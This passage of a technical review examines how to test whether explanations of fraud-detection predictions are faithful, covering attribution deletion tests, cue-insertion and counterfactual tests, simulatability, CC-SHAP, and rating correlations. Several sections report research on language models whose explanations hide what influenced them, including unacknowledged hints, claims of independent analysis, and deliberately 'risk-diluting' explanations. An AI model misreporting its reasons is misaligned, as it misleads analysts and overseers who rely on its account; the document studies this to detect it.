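The narrators at OCBC exaggerated SHAP values and misread ratios. Such errors are easier to prevent than to correct, and software could do those calculations before the language model writes anything. In *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. Their narratives described how the importance of features in a stock-prediction model had changed over six months. In one condition, the language model received only the monthly figures. The other conditions successively added trends calculated by software, statements about which features had overtaken others, and information about similar periods in the past.

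The language model had to attach an evidence label to every factual claim and state the claim in a fixed format. A program then calculated the share of claims that matched the evidence. The results below are for Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study.

| Evidence in the prompt | Supported claims | Trends correct | Overtaking correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly figures | 0.696 | 0.340 | 0.525 |
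| + calculated trends | 0.903 | 0.990 | 0.573 |
| + statements about overtaking | 0.996 | 0.931 | 1.000 |
| + similar past periods | 0.989 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

The improvement is large, and each calculation mainly fixed the type of error it was meant to fix. For fraud alerts, the equivalent would be putting "eight times the customer's 90-day mean" in the prompt instead of the amount and the mean.

The program checked only the claims in the fixed format, which could differ from the prose that an analyst would read. To test this, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read 400 of the narratives without the evidence and state whether a particular feature had become more or less important. It was right for 399 of them, so the prose conveyed the trends well. However, it gave the narratives only about 2 out of 5 for how well they combined the evidence into an interpretation, so an accurate narrative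 can evidently still just list the evidence.

Information about past periods slightly reduced the share of supported claims but raised people's average rating from 3.16 to 3.62 out of 5. Only ten people took part, each comparing two pairs of narratives, so the higher rating could be due to chance.

### Checking the list against the fraud model

All these methods treat the attributions as correct. To test the attributions themselves, researchers alter the case and run the predictive model again. If certain features really produced a high score, removing them should lower it, and keeping only those features should leave it roughly the same. *PROVEX* (2025), a study of explanations for alerts about computer intrusions, defines the two measures as follows:

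$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus E)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(E)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's original score, $f(x\setminus E)$ is its score without the features in the explanation, and $f(E)$ is its score with only those features. Lower sufficiency is better, despite the name. The explanations in *PROVEX* scored 0.82 for comprehensiveness and 0.15 for sufficiency.

Since most fraud models need a value for every feature, "removing" one usually means replacing it with a typical value. The table shows the results of this test for the features in the three narratives, under the simplifying assumption that the fraud model adds up the features' contributions. Removing the amount therefore lowers the log-odds by 2.6.

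| Features removed or kept | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: amount, device, merchant country | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| B: hour, account age, device | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| C: amount, device | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.12 |

A's features account for almost the whole score, and B's clearly don't. But the bank reviews only payments that score above 0.8, and removing either set of features would bring the payment below that threshold. So a test that checked only whether the alert disappeared would pass B.

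Neither measure checks whether an explanation correctly states which features raised the risk and which lowered it. The bank can check this by removing one feature at a time. Without the account's age, the score would rise from 0.91 to 0.95, which contradicts B's claim that the age raised the risk. The test can't detect C's invented payments, because there is no such feature to remove.

A real test has to run the fraud model again, since the sums in this example only restate the attributions. It also needs a comparison with randomly chosen features, because removing almost any feature changes the score a little. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), removing the five features that SHAP ranked highest changed the predicted probabilities by an average of 18.3 percentage points, compared with 16.3 for LIME's top five and 4.7 for five random features.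 Both methods clearly found features that mattered to the models, but the gap between them is too small to make SHAP obviously better.

### Overlapping features and impossible payments

Fraud models often have several features that measure nearly the same thing, which can make a deletion test misleading. Suppose the bank's model has two features for an unusual amount, one based on the past 90 days and the other on the past 30. The model adds 2.6 to the log-odds if either or both are high. When both are high, removing one doesn't change the score, because the model still adds 2.6 for the other. A bank that tested them separately would conclude that the amount didn't matter, although removing both would cut the score from 0.91 to 0.43.

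Because the features overlap, SHAP splits the credit between them and gives each 1.3. The new device, at 1.7, then becomes the top feature, and a narrative that named it as the main reason would get full marks for rank accuracy. The bank could avoid this by grouping related features and adding up their attributions before ranking them. It should also remove the whole group in deletion tests.

Replacing values can also produce an impossible payment. If the software changes "eight times the 90-day mean" to a typical ratio but leaves the amount and the mean as they were, the three numbers contradict each other. The fraud model never saw such a payment in training, so its score may mean very little. The freight study repeated its test while keeping every yes-or-no feature at a valid 0 or 1, and the results hardly changed: 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random features. This restriction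 rules out values that are impossible on their own, but it doesn't rule out impossible combinations. A bank could get more realistic results by copying all the related fields together from a genuine payment by a similar customer.

The test also works better for some models than for others. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), the fidelity score for XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, was about 0.62 whether the test removed the top three features or 82 of them. SHAP and LIME scored almost the same, so the test couldn't show which method described the model better. For a neural network explained with LIME, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.73 as the test removed more features. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that tests of this type have "severe limitations" as measures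 of faithfulness.

The faithfulness of attributions also varies with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested attributions for groups of similar models. SHAP failed the faithfulness test in 6% of cases on housing data and 26% on wine data, and LIME failed in 6% and 20%, respectively. A good result on other data is therefore weak evidence that the attributions for a bank's fraud model are faithful.

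### When attribution methods disagree

Two attribution methods can give different results for the same alert because they measure different things. Suppose the fraud model adds 2.6 to the log-odds of any payment above five times the customer's mean. SHAP compares a payment above that threshold with the reference payments, most of which are smaller, and gives the amount a large attribution. LIME looks at small changes to the payment. If the changed amounts are all between seven and nine times the mean, the score never changes, and LIME gives the amount an attribution of about zero. Both results are right, since the amount explains why the score is higher than usual, but a slightly smaller payment would have got the same score.

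Different SHAP programs can also give different values for the same prediction. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), which applies SHAP to financial data, notes that the values may change with the choice of reference cases and the number of times the software runs the model.

In Pratama and Tseng's loan system, SHAP and LIME shared only one of their top three features. Kendall's tau for the eight features in both top tens was 0.43, which could easily be due to chance with so few features. Their system averaged the two sets of scores before passing them to the language model. As they point out, averaging two rankings that disagree doesn't produce a consensus. A narrative could match the averaged list perfectly and still give an order that neither method supports.

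*Trust Triangle* tries to measure the disagreement on card-fraud data. It scales the scores from three attribution methods to lie between 0 and 1 and calculates the consistency of each feature as

$$\text{consistency}=1-\min(1,\,2s)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the three scores. If the methods gave the new device 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, $s$ would be 0.22 and the consistency 0.57. This is a useful warning that the device's importance depends on the method. High consistency is weaker evidence, because methods that all rely on unrealistic altered payments could agree and be wrong.

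*Trust Triangle* then combines consistency with other measures into a confidence score for each feature. Consistency makes up 40% of the score, and the strength of the feature's association with actual fraud makes up another 40%. That association is a poor guide to faithfulness, because a feature with no real connection to fraud would get a low confidence score even if the fraud model relied heavily on it.

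When methods agree on which features matter but not on their order, Pratama and Tseng suggest combining the sets of features and giving each feature equal weight. The narrative for the invented payment might then list the amount, the new device and the foreign merchant among the main reasons for the alert, without ranking them.

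## How is faithfulness tested when a language model makes the prediction itself?

A language model that detects fraud itself produces no list of attributions. It reads a payment, then writes a risk score and an explanation, and nothing guarantees that the same facts shaped both. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps completely. The model makes a decision, then receives the question and that decision in a new session and explains it, with no record of how it decided. The explanation may still be right, since the same model will probably weigh the same facts in a similar way, but it may instead be the reason people usually give for such a decision. Researchers therefore test self-explanations indirectly, by changing what the model reads and checking whether its answer and explanation change.

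### A language model as the fraud detector

Tan and colleagues presented one such system, FinFRE-RAG, at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. A conventional model first ranks the features of past transactions by importance, and the system keeps the top ten. For each new transaction, it finds past ones that match on as many of the main categories (such as card type) as possible, then picks the 20 with the most similar numerical values. It adds these to the prompt as sentences, each followed by whether the transaction was fraudulent. The language model then writes its score and explanation, and a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 counts as fraud.

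On real card payments, the past transactions raised GPT-OSS-120B's F1 score from 0.04 to 0.66. F1 combines the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent with the share of frauds caught. The best conventional model scored 0.82.

Tan and colleagues' measurements cover only the predictions and the running time, not whether the explanations were faithful, grounded or useful. Their only evidence on the explanations is a few examples, and they acknowledge the lack of systematic human review. In one example, the model justifies its score of 4 by listing five of the 20 past cases as frauds that resembled the new payment. An analyst could test grounding by looking up those five cases, but that wouldn't show that the score depended on them.

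One of the accuracy results suggests that such explanations could easily be unfaithful. The test set of simulated mobile payments contained only 13 frauds. For 11 of them, every past case that the system retrieved was a fraud, and for the other two, none was. With FinFRE-RAG, each of the six language models caught 11 of the 13 frauds (85%), so the labels of the past cases apparently decided the scores. Switching those labels while leaving the new payment unchanged would test this directly, but Tan and colleagues don't report such a test.

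### Changing a fact that the explanation cites

Suppose the bank replaces its fraud model with a language model. The new model gives the invented payment a score of 5 and writes narrative B, which attributes the score to the hour, the six-year-old account and the new device. The bank can test B by changing one fact at a time and running the model again. The results below are invented, and each score is an average over 20 runs.

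| Change to the payment | Role of the original fact in B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.8 |
| Time 14:10 instead of 03:10 | Main reason | 4.7 |
| Account open two months instead of six years | Raised the risk | 5.0 |
| Device in use for a year instead of new | Raised the risk | 3.9 |
| Amount equal to the 90-day mean instead of eight times it | Not mentioned | 2.3 |

The main reason given in B has almost no effect on the score. A newer account raises the score, which is the opposite of the effect described in B. Only the device affects the score as described. The last row is just as important, because testing only the facts cited in B would have missed the amount.

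The averages are necessary because the score could change from 5 to 4 by chance in a single run. A five-point scale also hides some effects. If a payment has three strong warning signs, removing one may leave the score at 5 even though the model used all three. The bank should look at the probability the model assigns to each score, if the software allows it, or change several facts together.

Replacing a fact is safer than deleting it, because the model may treat a missing value as evidence even if the prompt says it is missing. In Tan and colleagues' example of the $12 payment, the model, working without past cases, described the missing billing region as the only notable red flag. In a system like FinFRE-RAG, changing a fact can also change which past cases the system retrieves. The bank should keep the original 20 cases to test how the language model used the payment's details, and let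 the system retrieve cases again to test the whole system.

The model can also propose the change itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model tries to flip its own prediction with the smallest possible edit to its input, and a second run shows whether the prediction flips. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) applies a similar check to money-laundering alerts. The flip rate was 0.41 for a system that only retrieved evidence and 0.58 for one that also validated its counterfactuals, so many of the proposed changes still failed to flip the prediction. A second score, for how well explanations held up when the software removed evidence, rose from 0.57 to 0.76. This second score is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since an explanation may stop citing a record only because the record is no longer in the prompt.

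### Inserting a cue

Another test adds something to the model's input that shouldn't affect the score, such as the sentence "A senior colleague thinks this payment is genuine". If the score falls from 5 to 2, the sentence influenced the model, and a faithful explanation has to mention it. An explanation that cites only the customer's long history with the bank is unfaithful.

The simplest measure is the share of influenced cases in which the explanation mentions the cue. But a model could get 100% by mentioning the cue every time, whether or not it mattered. Cheah and colleagues therefore use Phi-CCT, a correlation that also takes account of cases in which the cue had no effect. Suppose a bank adds the colleague's opinion to 100 alerts:

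| | Explanation mentions the opinion | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Opinion changed the decision** | a = 40 | b = 10 |
| **Opinion didn't change the decision** | c = 30 | d = 20 |

$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}=\frac{800-300}{\sqrt{50\times50\times70\times30}}\approx0.22$$

The correlation is low because the explanations mention the opinion in 60% of the cases where it made no difference, compared with 80% of the cases it influenced.

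Cue tests cover only the cues that someone thought to insert. A model whose explanations reliably mention a colleague's opinion may still misreport how it used the amount. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) add in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that better models are less easily swayed by cues, which leaves fewer cases to examine where a cue influenced the prediction.

### Three faithfulness rates for the same texts

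Researchers also have to decide what counts as mentioning a cue. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave 12 language models exam questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a professor's suggestion. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Young then used three automated methods to classify whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

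| Method | Cases classified as faithful |
|---|---|
| Search for 38 patterns of words | 74.4% |
| The same search, then a majority vote by three language models on the remaining cases | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The rate for the word search is doubtful, because Young's breakdown by hint type implies about 82%. The other two rates match their breakdowns and still differ by 12.9 percentage points.

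Much of the gap comes from texts like one that Young describes, in which the model writes that the professor suggested B but that its own careful analysis also led to B. The word search classifies this text as faithful because the text mentions the professor, while Sonnet classifies it as unfaithful because the text presents the analysis as the real reason. Young considers both readings defensible, but Sonnet's seems more useful for fraud explanations. The model had switched to B after the hint appeared, so a claim of independent analysis would mislead an analyst about where the answer came from.

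For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the combined method classified 97.3% of cases as faithful and Sonnet classified 53.9%. Cohen's kappa between the two was only 0.06. The choice of method also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the combined method and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

A claim that a model's explanations are "83% faithful" therefore means little without the exact criterion used to judge faithfulness. With more than 10,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for each of the two main rates is less than two points wide, but it covers only sampling error, not the choice of method. Young had no human labels to show which method was closest to the truth. A bank should apply at least two methods to the same explanations, report the rate from each, and avoid comparing its figures with those from studies that used a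 different method.

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, ranked the same self-explanations with two entirely different faithfulness measures and found that the measures could disagree substantially about which explanations were the most faithful.

### Predicting the model's other decisions

An explanation that gives the real reasons for a decision should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. An analyst who reads that a new device was the main reason for a fraud score should expect a lower score for the same payment from a familiar phone.

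Mayne and colleagues turned this idea into a test. A language model answers a question about a case, such as whether an employee will leave a company, and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a second real case that differs from the first in at most two features. Another language model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first answer, and predicts the answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

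$$\text{normalised simulatability gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. A negative value means the explanations make predictions worse.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Results were averaged over five predictors. Explanations from every model helped the predictors, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The gains were smallest for the moral dilemmas (6.0% on average) and largest for one of the medical datasets (42.8%).

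A sensible explanation could help the predictor even if it had nothing to do with the model's actual reasons. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
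| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations consistently helped the predictor more than explanations from other model families. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that other models lack. But explanations from other families provided about 90% of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictor was a reasonable account of why any model might give that answer.

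Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors into giving the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Random variation in the models' answers accounts for some but not most of the failures. For Qwen3-32B, the explanations produced a gain of 35.6%, while a perfect predictor could have achieved 77.8%.

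None of the datasets concerned fraud, and the measure would need more care there. Most payments are legitimate, so a predictor can be right nearly every time without an explanation. If its accuracy rose from 98% to 98.5%, the gain would be 25%, although the explanations had corrected only one prediction in 200. A bank would get more informative results from pairs of payments near the alert threshold.

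Fraud analysts could also act as the predictors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a test in which human participants must predict the model's answer rather than give their own opinion. That instruction would matter even more for fraud analysts, because they have firm views about what looks suspicious.

### Comparing the words behind the prediction and the explanation

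Software can calculate SHAP values for a language model, but the process is slow. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, and in FinFRE-RAG a fairly small model, GPT-OSS-20B, takes about two seconds per card payment. Running every combination one after another would take about 35 minutes per alert, so researchers test a random sample.

Researchers can use SHAP values to check a language model's explanation of how it used each feature. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* did this with financial data and found models whose explanations described a feature as raising the prediction when its SHAP values showed that it strongly lowered it. The paper concludes that language models can't identify a feature's effect on their own classifications when the prompt contains no examples. Asking for a rationale only moderately improved the agreement between the explanations and the SHAP values.

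CC-SHAP avoids having to interpret the explanation at all. It measures how much each word of the input contributes to the prediction and how much the same word contributes to the text of the explanation, then compares the two patterns. Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, estimate the contribution of word $j$ to the prediction by hiding random sets of words:

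$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\bigl[P(s\cup\{j\})-P(s)\bigr]$$

$P(s)$ is the probability of the model's verdict when it sees only the words in $s$, and $N$ is the number of random sets. Each contribution is then divided by the sum of all the absolute contributions, which gives a list of shares $p_j$ for the prediction. The explanation gets its own list, $e_j$, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two:

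$$\text{CC-SHAP}=\frac{\sum_j p_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

It is 1 if the patterns are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In the invented shares below, each fact about the payment counts as one word.

| Fact in the prompt | Share for the score | Share for explanation A | Share for explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
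| New device | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Foreign merchant | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Account age | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Hour | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| **CC-SHAP** | | **0.98** | **0.30** |

Kuikel and colleagues applied CC-SHAP to 20 phishing emails and 20 genuine ones. They tested the original models rather than the versions they had trained on 5,000 emails.

| Model | CC-SHAP, phishing | CC-SHAP, genuine | Accuracy, phishing | Accuracy, genuine |
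|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 40% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.97 | 30% | 100% |
| WizardLM-2 7B | 0.12 | 0.19 | 80% | 95% |

The Llama models had almost perfect alignment but missed most of the phishing emails, while Wizard caught 16 of the 20 with very low alignment. Kuikel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and consistency. Results from three small, old models can't establish a trade-off, but they show that a high CC-SHAP score doesn't make a prediction trustworthy. One phishing email posed as a security survey from Chase Bank. Llama 2 classified it as legitimate, with the explanation that the link led to a secure website, and got a CC-SHAP score of 0.991. Wizard classified it correctly, with the explanation that the sender's address wasn't the bank's, but scored only 0.285.

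Llama 2's explanation could still be faithful if the words that made the email look official caused the wrong verdict. CC-SHAP can't be used to confirm this because it doesn't measure what the explanation claims. "The large amount raised the risk" and "the large amount lowered the risk" both depend heavily on the amount, so they could get similar scores. A bank that used CC-SHAP would also need to test the direction of each claim by changing the facts.

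### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

If software can score faithfulness, developers can train models to score higher. Cheah and colleagues tried this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They inserted a word into questions about everyday reasoning and recorded whether the added word changed the model's decision.

They first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether the word had made a difference. The correlation between the answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. The models had become better at detecting when a word changed their decisions, but they still often failed to mention such a word when explaining those decisions.

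A second method, reinforcement learning, rewarded an explanation for mentioning an influential word or leaving out one that had no influence. Phi-CCT reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. Half of the test cases involved an influential word, so if both kinds of error were equally common, the explanations correctly mentioned or omitted the word in roughly 77% and 70% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's figures for hints about what someone believes are higher (0.66 and 0.61), but the same two numbers appear for the yes-or-no training, so they may be a mistake.

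The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but not reliably to new kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama's correlation for hints about someone's belief was only 0.18, and Qwen showed no similar transfer. A bank that trained a model to disclose the influence of a colleague's opinion couldn't assume that the model would also disclose the influence of the amount or the labels of past cases.

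The influence labels came from the models before training, but training may have changed which words influenced their decisions. Some of the gain could therefore come from decisions that shifted towards the old labels. Cheah and colleagues didn't measure whether the models became less accurate. The explanations also became shorter, especially when the model left out the inserted word. Shorter explanations carry less risk of a false mention, but they may also omit context that an analyst needs.

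*Self-CTRL* (2026) uses a different reward, which scores an explanation by how well a judge can use it to predict the model's behaviour. "I flag every payment from a new device" would score highly if it were true, even though it describes a poor way to detect fraud. Developers need to check the trained model with a different test from the one used as the reward, because a model can learn to pass the test it trained on without becoming more faithful in general.

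## Do relevance and coherence scores track faithfulness?

Testing faithfulness requires access to the fraud model, or at least its attributions, whereas people or an LLM judge can rate relevance and coherence just by reading the explanations. If explanations with higher ratings were also more faithful, a fraud team could use ratings for most of its checks. Researchers can test for this relationship by having people or an LLM judge rate a set of explanations, measuring faithfulness without using those ratings, and calculating the correlation. The correlation depends heavily on whether the explanations come from one system or several.

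### Comparing systems and comparing explanations

In the invented results below, three language models each wrote four narratives. Raters scored each narrative for coherence from 1 to 5, and a program calculated what percentage of its claims about the fraud score matched the attributions.

| Model | Rating (faithfulness) of each narrative | Mean rating | Mean faithfulness | Correlation within the model |
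|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 (30%), 2 (50%), 3 (30%), 3 (50%) | 2.5 | 40% | 0 |
| Y | 3 (50%), 3 (70%), 4 (50%), 4 (70%) | 3.5 | 60% | 0 |
| Z | 4 (70%), 4 (90%), 5 (70%), 5 (90%) | 4.5 | 80% | 0 |

The models' average ratings and average faithfulness have a correlation of 1, so a bank could safely use the ratings to choose Z. But once Z is in use, analysts see only Z's narratives, and those rated 5 are no more faithful on average than those rated 4. Hiding low-rated narratives, as Zytek and colleagues suggest, would then remove faithful and unfaithful ones alike.

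Pooling all 12 narratives gives a correlation of 0.73 between ratings and faithfulness. All of it comes from differences between the models, so it isn't good evidence that ratings can identify faithful narratives.

In real systems, relevance and coherence scores could easily track faithfulness across different models but not across one model's explanations. A stronger language model usually writes better prose and also reads a table of attributions more accurately, so its averages for both are higher. Within one model, the prose hardly varies from alert to alert, while faithfulness may depend on something that doesn't show in the prose, such as whether the attributions are surprising.

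### Twelve fraud systems

Soh and colleagues compared 12 systems that write fraud reports, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. They don't report how their criteria correlate, but their tables of average scores are enough to calculate this. The values below are Spearman's correlations between each criterion and the one they call faithfulness, which measures grounding.

| Criterion | Yelp reviews | Amazon reviews | Advertising companies |
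|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (agreement with the label) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Helpfulness | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Conciseness | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

On Yelp, ranking the systems by consistency almost reproduces their ranking by grounding. On the advertising data, the relationship is much weaker, and conciseness tracks grounding most closely of the three criteria. With only 12 systems, the correlation of 0.55 is a rough estimate, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.86. The system that Soh and colleagues built comes first on every criterion in the table, which raises all the correlations. Without it, the correlation for consistency falls only slightly on Yelp, to 0.92, but drops to 0.42 on the advertising data. The correlation for conciseness on Yelp falls to 0.10.

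Despite the correlation of 0.94, a high consistency score doesn't mean that a report is well grounded. On Yelp, the other 11 systems averaged between 3.70 and 4.46 for consistency but only between 1.71 and 2.44 for grounding. The runner-up, DGP, had the highest average of the 11 on both. Its reports nearly always agreed with their labels, but they often made claims that the records didn't support.

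Some of the correlation may also come from the judge. GPT-5.5 gave all the scores, and it may give a report that makes a good overall impression higher marks on every criterion. People seem to do something similar. In *XplainLLM* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 50 people rated explanations of a language model's answers to common-sense questions, and how understandable the explanations seemed had a correlation of 0.71 with how trustworthy they seemed. Clear explanations may deserve more trust, but a general impression could also explain this correlation. Using a different judge for each criterion would reduce the problem.

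More importantly, the 12 systems generated arguments for a label they were given instead of explaining a fraud model's decision, so the table can't show whether a consistent report is faithful to such a model. The table also contains only averages, so it can't show whether a system's more consistent reports are better grounded than its others.

### Readable explanations of scam videos

A study of scam videos also found both a high correlation and a large gap. In *Beyond Risk Cues*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models decide whether YouTube videos were scams and explain their verdicts. GPT-5.5 and two people scored the explanations of 200 videos from 1 to 5 for readability (clarity and fluency) and soundness (whether logic and evidence supported the explanation). The raters didn't know which model had written each explanation.

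| Model | Readability, GPT-5.5 | Readability, people | Soundness, GPT-5.5 | Soundness, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untrained | 4.86 | 4.87 | 2.90 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained on labelled videos | 4.93 | 4.95 | 3.96 | 4.03 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained on debates | 4.95 | 4.97 | 4.05 | 4.11 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B, untrained | 4.54 | 4.62 | 3.02 | 3.21 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B, trained on labelled videos | 4.90 | 4.92 | 3.91 | 3.99 |
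| GLM-4.1V 9B, trained on debates | 4.96 | 4.95 | 4.19 | 4.33 |

Across the six versions, the rank correlation between readability and soundness is 0.94 for GPT-5.5's scores and 0.84 for people's. Yet the Qwen model without special training on scam videos scored 4.86 for readability and only 2.90 for soundness. Training on debates raised its soundness by 1.15 points but its readability by only 0.09, because readability was already close to the maximum. Readability scores alone would therefore have shown almost no difference between a model with mediocre reasoning and one with good reasoning.

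The model's wrong answers probably explain some of the low soundness ratings. The raters saw the correct answers, including which of 12 categories each video belonged to, and the untrained Qwen model was poor at choosing the category. Its F1 score, averaged over the categories, was 27.7%, compared with 75.8% after training on labelled videos. An explanation that argues for the wrong category will seem unsound even if it accurately reports why the model chose it. Soundness in this study therefore measures how well an explanation fits the video, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

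### A correlation for single explanations

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measured the correlation within individual models, but its explanations were highlighted words rather than prose and did not concern fraud. Language models judged how two sentences were logically related, and an attribution method then highlighted the 20% of words with the highest scores.

Basu and Chakraborty measured plausibility by comparing the highlighted words with the words people had marked as justifying the answer. The score was the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. To measure faithfulness, they kept the highlighted words, deleted or replaced the rest, and checked how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random word sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserved less of the prediction than the highlighted words did.

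In a film review, for example, an attribution method might highlight "gorgeous" and "seductive". The model gives the full sentence a 0.78 probability of being positive, and an empty sentence 0.50. If the two words alone give 0.72, they preserve

$$\frac{0.72-0.50}{0.78-0.50}\approx0.79$$

of the prediction. If 46 of the 50 random sets preserve less, the win rate is 92%.

For each of three models, with about 400 examples per model, the correlation between plausibility and win rate, the measure of faithfulness, was between −0.04 and 0.04. Basu and Chakraborty note that a study of this size could have missed a correlation below about 0.14. But even at 0.14, plausibility would account for only about 2% of the variation in win rate.

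This is the clearest evidence that plausibility and faithfulness can be unrelated within a model, but it has an important weakness. The faithfulness test itself was unstable. On this task, the words highlighted for one model, Llama 3.2, beat 86.4% of random sets when the researchers deleted the other words and only 42.6% when they replaced them with words from other texts. Noise in either measure pushes a correlation towards zero:

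$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{rating}}\,R_{\text{test}}}$$

$R$ is the reliability of each measure, the share of its variation that isn't noise. The effect could be large for fraud explanations because raters agree so poorly. In the study of financial answers, the intraclass correlation for one expert's relevance scores was at most 0.119. If relevance tracked faithfulness perfectly and the faithfulness test had a reliability of 0.8, a study with one such expert would still find a correlation of only about 0.31. Averaging five experts' scores would raise it to about 0.57. A bank that finds a weak correlation should therefore check how well its raters agree before concluding that relevance is unrelated to faithfulness.

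### Real evidence in a misleading explanation

Researchers can also test whether deliberately misleading explanations get lower scores. An and colleagues did this with 18 scam messages from email, text messages and social media. Their detector identified the ten words in each message that most influenced its score. GPT-5.2 then wrote explanations under two sets of instructions. The "risk-aligned" explanations presented these words as signs of a scam. The "risk-diluting" ones presented the same words as harmless, for example as "standard security workflow". GPT-5.2 also wrote both kinds of explanation without being given these words.

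Twenty-eight people, recruited mainly through universities, each rated nine explanations. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them too. The table shows the average scores for explanations that used the detector's words, with the risk-aligned version first and the risk-diluting version second.

| Criterion | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.27 → 3.00 | 4.89 → 1.00 | 5.00 → 1.50 |
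| Clarity | 4.27 → 3.50 | 5.00 → 4.11 | 5.00 → 2.25 |
| Perceived evidence grounding | 3.89 → 3.66 | 5.00 → 3.44 | 5.00 → 4.50 |
| Appropriateness | 4.14 → 3.22 | 5.00 → 1.22 | 5.00 → 1.50 |
| Reasoning support | 3.92 → 3.14 | 4.89 → 2.33 | 5.00 → 1.50 |

An and colleagues compared each person's own ratings and found that scores for evidence fell by only 0.39, although the 95% confidence interval (−0.16 to 0.94) means a fairly large drop is still possible. Helpfulness scores fell by 1.41 in the same comparison. The researchers call this pattern a grounding illusion, because an explanation can seem well supported while leading the reader to dismiss a correct warning.

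An and colleagues measure the illusion by subtracting the average of the helpfulness, appropriateness and reasoning support scores from the evidence score. For the risk-diluting explanations, the gap was 0.54 for people, 1.92 for GPT-5.4 and 3.00 for Gemini. They take the larger gaps as a sign that LLM judges may give too much weight to cited evidence. But the gaps are large mainly because both LLM judges gave very low marks for helpfulness and appropriateness, so they did detect the problem. The high evidence scores aren't necessarily mistakes either, since the criterion covers only whether an explanation refers to specific cues in the message, and these explanations did. The evidence score can be misleading when it is used alone or averaged with the others.

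The comparison with explanations written without the detector's words is more worrying. Among risk-aligned explanations, people rated these slightly higher on average than the ones that used the detector's words, both for evidence (3.96 and 3.89) and for reasoning support (4.09 and 3.92). Giving GPT-5.2 the detector's words made no visible difference to how well supported its explanations seemed. GPT-5.2 may have chosen many of the same words by itself, since scams tend to contain obvious warning signs. An and colleagues don't report how often it did, so the ratings can't show whether people missed real differences in faithfulness.

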